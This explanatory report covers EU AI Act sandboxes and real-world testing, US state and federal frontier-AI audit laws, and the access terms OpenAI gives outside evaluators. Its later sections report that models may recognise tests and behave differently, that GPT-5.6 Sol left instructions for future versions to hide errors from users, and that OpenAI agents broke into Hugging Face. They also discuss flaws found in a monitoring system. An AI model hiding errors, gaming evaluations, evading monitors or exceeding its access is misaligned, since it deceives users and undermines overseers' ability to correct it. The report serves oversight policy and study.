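An exit report is more useful than a company's own account because a public authority wrote it after watching the work, but it is not a certificate. CADE Project's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes* explains that under the Commission's December 2025 draft, the exit report and the written proof showed participation and learning but did not declare that the system complied with the Act. The final rules appeared in the Official Journal on 11 November 2026,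 according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen*.

The authority has mixed aims, since the Act's objectives for sandboxes include innovation and faster market access as well as learning for regulators. It cannot fine a prospective provider for breaching the Act if the provider keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, though the provider remains liable for any damage it causes. This gives providers a reason to show the regulator problems they would otherwise hide. The public may not learn of these problems, because the exit report can be published only if both the provider and the authority agree. The authority must publish annual reports, or at least extracts, covering incidents and lessons from the sandbox as a whole.

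### Testing in real-world conditions

A provider can also test a high-risk system on real people outside a sandbox. These rules took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions for providers*, so providers can run trials well before they must complete a conformity assessment.

The provider must first write a **real-world testing plan**. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI Measures in Support of Innovation* requires the plan to describe:

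- the objectives and methodology
- the places, people and period that the test will cover
- how the provider will organise, conduct and monitor it.

The provider sends the plan to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator for products on sale. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, the authority has 30 days to respond. If it doesn't, and national law doesn't require explicit approval, the provider may treat the plan as approved, even if nobody at the authority has read it.

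The other conditions mostly protect the people involved. They must give informed consent and may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Police trials don't need consent if seeking it would make the test impossible, but in that case neither the test nor its outcome may harm the subjects. Qualified staff must oversee the trial, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The trial can last six months, with one extension of six months if the provider explains why it is needed. The provider must report serious incidents and tell the authority the final outcome. Inspectors may arrive unannounced.

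These are good protections, but Article 60 sets no minimum number of participants and no result that counts as success. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system causes serious harm to one person in every 200, and a provider tries it on 300 people. The chance that the trial produces no serious harm at all is

0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

So more than one trial in five would show no serious harm. If the provider then sold the system to customers who used it on 100,000 people, about 500 of them would suffer serious harm. A regulator could have been right to approve the plan, since the trial exposed few people and staff could reverse the decisions.

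### Ethics review

Approval under Article 60 doesn't replace any ethics review that EU or national law requires. Funders and universities often require one as well. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research funding programme, asks applicants to include an ethics self-assessment in their proposal. Applicants check a list of possible issues, which includes developing or using AI, and explain how they will deal with any that apply. The Commission then screens the proposals with the help of ethics experts, and proposals that raise complex or serious issues get a fuller assessment. The experts can ask for safeguards, such as an independent ethics adviser, and these become obligations under the grant.

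Applicants complete the ethics self-assessment before they do the research, so they have no results to evaluate. They use it to predict what might go wrong for participants or society, and the experts check whether they have missed anything and whether the proposed safeguards are adequate.

An ethics committee reviewing a study typically asks what could happen to the participants, whether they understand what they are agreeing to, how the researchers chose them and who will see their data. It also weighs the risks against the expected benefits. The AI Act's consent rules overlap with some of this. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* states that participants must be told about the nature and objectives of a test, and any inconvenience it may cause them, before they agree to take part.

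The invented team building a detector of deceptive model answers now wants to show 200 volunteers a mixture of true and false answers, with the detector's warnings beside them, to find out whether the warnings help. A committee would want to know whether any of the false answers gave dangerous medical advice, and whether the researchers would correct the false answers afterwards. It might object if the study were too small to be informative, because volunteers would then face even a slight risk without any benefit. It would not try to predict whether the detector works, since the study is meant to find that out, and it could rightly approve the study even if every member expected the detector to fail.

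A funder learns even less from ethics approval when the research poses no risk to participants. If the team ran its detector on stored answers, with no volunteers and no personal data, a committee might have nothing to review, and the ethics paperwork would be the same whether the detector was excellent or useless.

### A system that passes and later fails

This case is invented too. A company builds software that rejects unsuitable job applicants, which is a use listed in Annex III, so the company assesses itself. It tests the software on past applications that include 5,000 from people whom recruiters had judged to be qualified. It decides that wrongly rejecting up to 5% of them is acceptable. The results are:

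| Qualified applicants | Number | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| With a career break | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Without a career break | 4,900 | 147 (3%) |
| All | 5,000 | 187 (3.7%) |

The company records the overall figure, concludes that the software meets the requirements and starts selling it. A hospital buys it to hire nurses, among whom career breaks are common. If 30% of the hospital's qualified applicants have had one, the software wrongly rejects

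0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 3% = 14.1%

of them, nearly four times the rate in the company's file. The software hasn't changed. It was always bad at assessing people with career breaks, and the company's test included very few of them.

The approval showed that the company had followed a procedure and taken legal responsibility for a documented claim. This has some value because, once nurses complain, a regulator can demand the file and see that the 3.7% figure was based on 100 people with career breaks. But no outsider had confirmed the figure, and the company had no evidence that it would hold for nurses. The approval also did not show that the software chose better than the hospital's own staff would have, since the company never compared them.

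The failure doesn't by itself prove that the company broke the law. If its documentation named hospitals as customers, the test data were probably unsuitable, and the company was wrong to conclude that the software complied. If the company had limited the software to hiring programmers, and the hospital ignored the limit, the assessment may have been correct for that use.

A notified body might have asked for results by career history, but only if someone there had thought of it. A trial at the hospital would have been a better test. The software would have wrongly rejected about 28 of 200 qualified applicants, while the company's figure implied seven or eight. Recruiters who reviewed the rejected applications by hand would probably have noticed. Article 60 allows a trial like this, but the company can decide not to run one.

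## Laws and accords that require frontier developers to be evaluated

The approval rules in the EU's AI Act mostly cover systems with a particular purpose, such as choosing between job applicants. But a frontier developer's model can be built into thousands of different products, and it may be dangerous even before then, while only the developer's staff are using it. Lawmakers have therefore started to write rules for the developers.

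These rules take three forms. A **disclosure duty** requires the developer to disclose publicly how it evaluated a model and whether outsiders took part. An **audit duty** requires the developer to hire an outsider to check its work. **Auditor rules** set out who may sell audits and how auditors must behave, but don't require any developer to buy one. California enacted two laws on AI audits in September 2026, but a developer there can comply with both without being audited.

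### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie says it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before releasing a new model, these companies must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

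A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that. The disclosure still has some value because journalists and large customers can compare developers and ask why one used none, but the law relies on them to apply the pressure. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as making a false statement or breaking the company's own framework. An alarming test result is not a violation, so the company may release the model if its framework permits that.

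New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The state amended it after the legislature passed it, and the final version is close to SB 53. Large developers must publish their frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, but they do not have to hire an auditor.

### The European code and the Commission's own tests

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with **systemic risk**, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The provider's own staff can carry out these evaluations.

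The EU's Code of Practice is more demanding, but it is voluntary. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, a developer may follow the Code or show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Developers that sign must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models, as well as doing their own tests. The Code's appendix on model evaluations allows two exceptions:

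1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing model that qualifies as a safe reference.
2. The developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint one.

A developer that relies on the second exception must treat the missing evaluation as an added source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is reasonable, since few organisations can test a model's ability to help with biological weapons. However, a developer could itself cause a shortage of evaluators by offering so little time or access that no serious evaluator accepts.

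Developers also set much of the standard. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories define their own tiers of risk, which must be measurable and include at least one that no model has yet reached. They must leave a safety margin for errors, such as a test that fails to reveal everything a model can do. If the risk is unacceptable, they must act, for instance by restricting the model or withdrawing it from sale. They send the AI Office a full report before release, but publish only a summary, and only where publication is needed to reduce risk.

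After release, the Code's signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safety constraints. Evaluators need these versions because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of carrying one out, and a user may find a way around the refusal. The Code also bars signatories from legal or technical retaliation against evaluators who test in good faith and disclose responsibly. Evaluators can normally publish within 30 business days and do not need the developer's approval, but the developer chooses who gets free access, using criteria it must publish.

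Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance when the provider's documents don't settle the question. It can appoint independent experts to do the work. It can also demand access to the model through an API (a connection that lets software send the model inputs and receive its answers) or other technical means, including access to source code. The Act leaves the details, including how the experts take part, to separate implementing rules.

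If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not have to test any particular model, so the value of its testing power under Article 92 depends heavily on how often it uses that power and how many capable testers it can find.

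### Audit duties in Illinois and in Congress

Illinois has gone further than California or New York. Its SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the bill. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access, record-keeping and publishing the results. Tam calls these "compliance audits" and says they start in 2028, so no developer has to have one yet.

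A compliance audit checks whether a company does what its framework and the law require. If the framework requires a hacking test before every release, the auditor can ask for the records of each test. This is useful because a company under commercial pressure may skip a step it promised to take. But a company could pass with a poor framework or a hacking test that is far too easy. Finding these flaws requires an **adequacy assessment**, in which the evaluator judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

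The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require both. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. Its duties increase with a company's size, measured over the previous 36 months. A "large" frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

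Every large developer would have to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with its own framework. Neither company could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make any part of the fee depend on the result. The auditor would get access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed. Its report would have to:

- state whether the developer had substantially complied, and explain any material departures from the framework
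- assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed
- name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would reduce the problem of poor ones.

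Very large developers would also need an adequacy assessment. They would have to hire an **independent verification organisation** (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over a finished draft before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether the fixes were adequate.

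The standard for an adequacy assessment is unusual. The IVO must judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model produces benefits worth $20 billion a year and has a 1% annual chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage each year is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

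On a simple reading of the bill, the model would pass, even though many people would find a 1% annual chance of such a disaster intolerable. The evaluator would also have to estimate the model's benefits, which safety tests don't measure, and the most convenient source of estimates would be the developer.

If an IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary would need a fresh finding to renew it. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. For less urgent problems, the bill relies on publication, follow-up reports and fines of up to $1 million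 a day for failing to carry out duties such as giving the IVO access. A developer that had received a critical report could keep selling its model while it disputed the remedy.

None of this is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. The new version would add audit requirements for work in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers while a Republican remains president, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects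 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) concludes that the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed AB 1405 and SB 813. Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, calls them the first regulatory framework for AI auditors in the United States. AB 1405 applies to anyone who sells a "covered" AI audit, meaning an assessment of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, auditors must register with the state's Government Operations Agency before offering these audits.

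AB 1405 has three independence rules:

1. An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
2. It may not evaluate its own earlier work.
3. It may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit.

The second rule addresses a common conflict of interest, since a consultancy that designed a developer's safeguards would have to criticise its own work if it found that they failed. The third rule addresses the same conflict for individuals, but its one-year period is fairly short. Someone who designed a safeguard and left the company 13 months ago could lead the audit of it without breaking that rule, so only the general rule about interests would cover the conflict.

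The law also requires the auditor to report the audit's scope and objectives, the results with supporting documents, the remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The auditor must describe the audit's limitations, sign a dated statement of compliance, and keep reports and documents for at least ten years. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. According to Mondaq, licensed accountants automatically satisfy some of the independence and reporting rules. This avoids duplication, but an accounting licence isn't evidence of the ability to test an AI model.

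SB 813 creates a voluntary, higher tier. An auditor that demonstrates expertise in assessing AI risks can apply for official designation as an IVO. California's IVOs share a name with those in the FRONTIER Act, but no Californian developer has to hire one. The incentive to do so is legal protection. If somebody sues a company over harm from its model, having had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor but notes that the exact meaning is unclear. A developer might therefore buy an audit mainly to show it to a judge, in which case it would want a report that looks thorough but have mixed feelings about one that found problems.

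Nine days later, the governor signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of the deadlines forward. The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and open the register of auditors in 2027 (Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December). By 16 November 2026, it must also recommend whether California should place IVOs inside frontier developers' offices and have them verify the developers' frameworks and risk assessments. The order also raises the possibility of a "kill switch" for frontier models. It calls for these measures to be studied but doesn't impose them. In Virginia, which is at an earlier stage, the legislature has asked a commission to recommend a licensing law.

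### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They agreed to watch for risks, set up internal controls and have outsiders check that they work. An independent committee of each company's board is meant to oversee the findings and the response to them. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it risks embarrassment but no legal penalty.

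Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a serious gap because it doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from stricter qualifications. Her argument is still correct, because the accord contains no rule on independence for a company to break.

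The table compares the instruments as they stood in December 2026.

| Instrument | Who is bound | What is evaluated, and against what | Who evaluates | What is published, and what can follow | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | Systemic risks, using state-of-the-art methods | The provider; the Commission if it chooses | Commission can fine the provider or restrict or recall the model | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
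| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign | Systemic risks, against the developer's own risk tiers | The developer and independent outsiders, with two exceptions | Summaries where needed; developer must deal with unacceptable risk | Operating; voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Catastrophic risks, under the developer's own framework | The developer; outsiders optional | Framework and risk summaries; fines for violations | In force |
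| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much as in SB 53 | The developer | Frameworks; fines for violations | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Compliance, every year | Independent third party | Audit results, under the law's publication rules | Enacted; audits from 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors | Controls needed to comply with state law, if a company wants an audit | Registered auditors | Public register; removal and referral for violations | Enacted; registration compulsory from 2029 |
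| California SB 813 | Auditors that want IVO status | AI risks, if a company wants an audit | Designated IVOs | IVOs' annual reports to the state; courts may consider an audit | Enacted; criteria due by May 2027 |
| California Order N-9-26 | The state agency | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Recommendations to the governor | In force |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Third party without a financial interest | Summary and redacted report; fines for violations | Bill |
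| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Very large frontier developers | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Licensed IVO | Summary and redacted report; possible suspension of the model | Bill |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, without set criteria | Outside auditors or evaluators, undefined | Board committee oversees the response; no legal penalty | Operating; voluntary |

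### A developer that hires a lenient auditor

Imagine a developer whose framework promises a hacking test for every new model, including models that only its own staff use. Last spring it was in a hurry and skipped the test for one internal model. It now hires the firm that designed its safety controls. The firm agrees to examine only models that are on sale, and it reports that everything is in order. (Desai worries about much the same arrangement.)

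This developer could easily satisfy SB 53's disclosure duty by truthfully stating that an outside firm had taken part. Skipping the promised test would violate its framework, and the attorney general could fine it, but only if someone discovered the omission. An employee might report it, but the auditor would not, because it had agreed not to look.

An audit duty works better if the law specifies what the audit must include. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's framework has to apply to each of its frontier models, and the auditor has to decide whether the developer substantially complied with it. An audit that left out the internal models could not properly support that conclusion, so the auditor would have to ask about the missing test or sign a finding it hadn't checked. However, the bill's conflict rule for compliance audits might not exclude a firm that designed the developer's controls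 the previous year. If the firm owns no shares in the developer and charges a fixed fee, it may have no "financial interest" in it. The bill requires regulators to write stricter conflict rules for IVOs, but not for compliance auditors.

AB 1405 would exclude the firm, at least from a covered audit, because the firm would be evaluating its own work. The developer could then cancel the audit, since California doesn't require one, or find a lenient firm with no previous connection to the company. This second firm would satisfy the rules on earlier work and former employees. One could argue that its hope for another contract next year impairs its objectivity, but on that reading almost no auditor that depends on its clients for fees could register.

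Combining an audit duty with auditor rules would catch more cases than either does alone, but a developer can't currently count on the states to combine them. Illinois imposes the audit duty, and AB 1405 is mainly about compliance with California's laws, so its independence rules may not cover an audit done to meet Illinois's requirement.

Even the combination can't detect an auditor who has no forbidden connection and simply doesn't try very hard. That requires somebody to repeat the work. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. Suppose that she did this for a random 10% of reports. A lenient IVO that reported twice a year would write ten reports in five years, and its chance of avoiding any repeat would be

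0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

Repeating evaluations with a second team is a decent deterrent only if that team is less lenient than the first and would notice what it missed. The bill doesn't set a rate for repeats, so the Under Secretary could order none.

The FRONTIER Act would also require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. This could make IVOs so cautious that they list every conceivable weakness, and officials might then struggle to find the important ones. But the bill would protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Transparency Coalition compares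 AI auditors to accountants and recalls that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's books. An IVO would face less legal risk than Andersen did, though it could still lose its licence and its reputation.

In Europe, a developer might meet its commitments under the Code of Practice with a lenient evaluator, provided that the evaluator was qualified and formally independent. The developer would still have to send the AI Office a report, and an official who found the results implausibly good could have the Commission test the model. No other arrangement already in force lets someone the developer didn't choose check the results. The White House Accord has no such protection, and a developer that used a lenient evaluator could accurately claim to have kept its promise.

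### Cost, secrecy and overlapping rules

Industry groups mostly object to the number of different rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, opposed a Connecticut AI law, arguing that it would create a "fragmented regulatory environment". CCIA says states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA's chief economist estimates that replacing state AI laws with federal ones would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035.

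That estimate is weak evidence against audits. About $561 billion of it, or 94%, is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and it depends on CCIA's own assumptions. He published it in November 2025, before Illinois enacted its audit duty. The count of 131 laws covers AI of every kind, whereas only a handful of states regulate frontier developers' safety work. A company could fairly reply that even three similar laws mean three sets of definitions, deadlines and forms.

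The original FRONTIER Act would have solved this by barring states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws it targeted. Rep. Obernolte's office defended the clause as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. State politicians of both parties have resisted such federal limits. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze on state AI laws in another federal proposal. One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own frontier AI bill died after the White House opposed it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the lawmakers warned in the letter that the industry would use such a provision to get state measures struck down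 in court.

In November, Trahan proposed a compromise called floor preemption, under which federal law sets a minimum and more protective state laws survive. This would reassure the states, but a company might still face several sets of rules. Lawmakers could accept one audit for several purposes, which would reduce duplication while keeping the stricter standards. According to Mondaq, SB 813 already lets a company reuse an earlier report that meets substantially similar requirements, after an analysis of what the report left out.

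The objection about cost is stronger for small companies than for the ones these laws mainly target. Suppose a compliance audit costs $5 million a year, an invented figure. Over three years, that is $15 million, or 1.5% of the $1 billion a company must have spent on AI development to count as large under the FRONTIER Act. The audit would also take up engineers' time and might delay a release, but a company of this size could still afford it. A start-up with 20 employees could not, and Desai warns that an expensive process could leave gaps in the market by shutting out smaller firms. The bill's thresholds exempt most of these firms from the audit requirement.

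Secrecy is a harder problem, because a thorough auditor needs to see the things a developer most wants to protect, such as its training methods and the weaknesses in its security. A leak could help a criminal or a foreign government. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would let developers require auditors to work on their premises and restrict copying and even note-taking. Developers could also redact trade secrets and security information from the published report if they explained why. These measures address much of the problem, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to check one record against another. The bill guards more carefully against excessive restrictions on IVOs, whose reports must describe any material limit on access. Officials can also ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seems too broad.

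MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, says outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. A bill he introduced in November would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to examine a model before its release. Government testers may have information about weapons that private auditors aren't allowed to see. But they would probably publish less, and the bill would let a developer release its model if they missed the deadline.

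Not all developers oppose audits. OpenAI said in September that it supported the parts of the FRONTIER Act that require them. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time it had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. A large developer has some selfish reasons to do so. It can afford the fees, a federal law might spare it from stricter state laws, and an audit requirement would also bind competitors that currently admit no outside auditors.

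## The terms on which developers admit outside evaluators

The European Commission can demand access to a frontier model, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. Otherwise, an outside evaluator normally gets inside access to a frontier developer only if the developer agrees. Their contract largely determines what the evaluator can find and what it can say publicly.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with organisations that test its models before release. Under these contracts, an evaluator can publish its work for research purposes if the publication reveals no confidential information and OpenAI approves it in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. It also includes the contract's terms, so if OpenAI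 blocked a publication, the evaluator could not freely quote the clause OpenAI had relied on.

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. Several evaluators have published reports after a review, including METR, a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers. The approval right has not kept everything secret, but readers of these reports can't tell what the review removed.

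Evaluators have more freedom once a model is on sale. According to answers, apparently from OpenAI, in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), evaluators who test the released model on their own can publish without approval. An evaluator that found something alarming before release could therefore repeat the test afterwards and publish the second result, but by then the company would already have decided to release the model. According to the same answers, OpenAI has the final say over what its system cards contain.

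### What each level of access can establish

Suppose a developer claims that its model doesn't hide its mistakes from users. An evaluator with the same access as a customer, through a public interface, can give the model tasks it will probably fail and check whether it admits failing. One clear lie would disprove the claim, but even a thousand honest answers would support it less than they appear to, because some models can recognise a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless during testing and behave differently in use.

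A developer can also provide a model before its release, a version without some of its safeguards, or the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI says it gave each of these to some of the organisations that tested GPT-5. Removing safeguards exposes abilities that refusals would hide. The chain of thought may show that the model noticed a mistake but did not mention it in its answer. An evaluator who saw only the answer could easily assume that the model had missed the mistake.

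An evaluator can find out when a behaviour began by testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model that the developer saves during training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users. Someone testing only the final version could miss this if later training had suppressed it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. To study such risks, an evaluator needs access to the models that only the developer's staff use.

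Training data and reward records can help explain a behaviour. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the software gave full marks to reports that concealed a failure, training made concealment more likely. The same records can show that a good test result is misleading. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, who uses the example of testing whether models resist being shut down. He says that without the training data, an evaluator can't establish whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test.

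Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box tests, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs, from white-box methods, which examine its internals to explain its behavior. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also argue that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to find hidden risks. Researchers can still interpret only part of those internals, so white-box access supplements other evidence but doesn't replace it.

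To learn what the company does when a model misbehaves, the evaluator also needs access to its code, records and staff. A log might show that monitoring software flagged a hidden mistake, and internal messages might show that nobody read the alert for a week. Staff are especially useful because they know which records exist. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

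A developer can give an outside evaluator full access to one training run. The evaluator could then describe that run in detail but say very little about the rest of the company.

### Four sets of terms at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine the system it uses to monitor AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its live safeguards, but they did not verify the fixes.

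OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions, but they did disclose this restriction, so readers know that the summary may have been redacted but not whether it was. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* notes that the evaluators did not intend the pilot to provide full public transparency about the system. This was a reasonable choice for a first attempt, since a detailed account of the flaws might have helped somebody exploit them.

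Apollo's pilot is much larger. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work within OpenAI for four months. If they all work full-time, that is 24 person-months, compared with about one and a half for the summer pilot. They will study whether models try to subvert the methods that people use to align and control them. This breaks down into four questions:

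1. Does training encourage subversion?
2. Can tests provoke it?
3. Does it happen when OpenAI uses the models internally?
4. Would the reasoning behind it be detectable?

Apollo will see relevant code, training data and results, and can query checkpoints. But UA.News reports that the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. It also chooses which employees may talk to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest candidates.

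Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes a further restriction in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), under which Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. An engineer might tell Apollo, for example, that somebody switched off a monitor for a weekend. The engineer could be mistaken, so requiring confirmation makes sense. But if Apollo can't access the logs, only OpenAI can confirm the claim, and asking OpenAI might reveal who had talked, especially if few employees had permission to. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

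Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. It will spend six weeks on site from early December, a period that includes Christmas and the New Year. It can ask for more access during the review, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disagreements can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as independent.

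In the table, a dash means no information.

| Term | OpenAI's policy and contract excerpts, November 2025 | METR and Redwood pilot | Apollo pilot | Transluce pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | — | Three weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Approval of the evaluator's staff | — | — | — | OpenAI must approve them |
| Payment | OpenAI offers it to all evaluators, whatever their results | — | Fee: —. OpenAI provides computing | No fee. OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
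| Access | By default, models intended for release; more if the evaluation needs it | Internal code, documents and some staff | Chosen models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; chosen tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Redaction | OpenAI approves every publication | OpenAI can redact the public summary | OpenAI can request removal of confidential material, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
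| Right to disclose limits | Contract terms are confidential | Evaluators can't disclose redactions | Apollo can explain redactions and refusals to attest | Transluce can report refused access and the effect of redactions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. If Transluce found that such a model deceives its users, it could not publish the result, even if employees were already relying on the model to write code. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so people with power over OpenAI should at least learn of the problem.

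On 16 November, OpenAI announced two other agreements alongside its agreement with Apollo. METR will study misaligned behaviour (broadly, behaviour the developers did not intend) in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Within that run, METR will set its own priorities and can sample checkpoints and read monitoring records. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the arrangement was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR also have a preliminary agreement for another assessment of the monitoring system.

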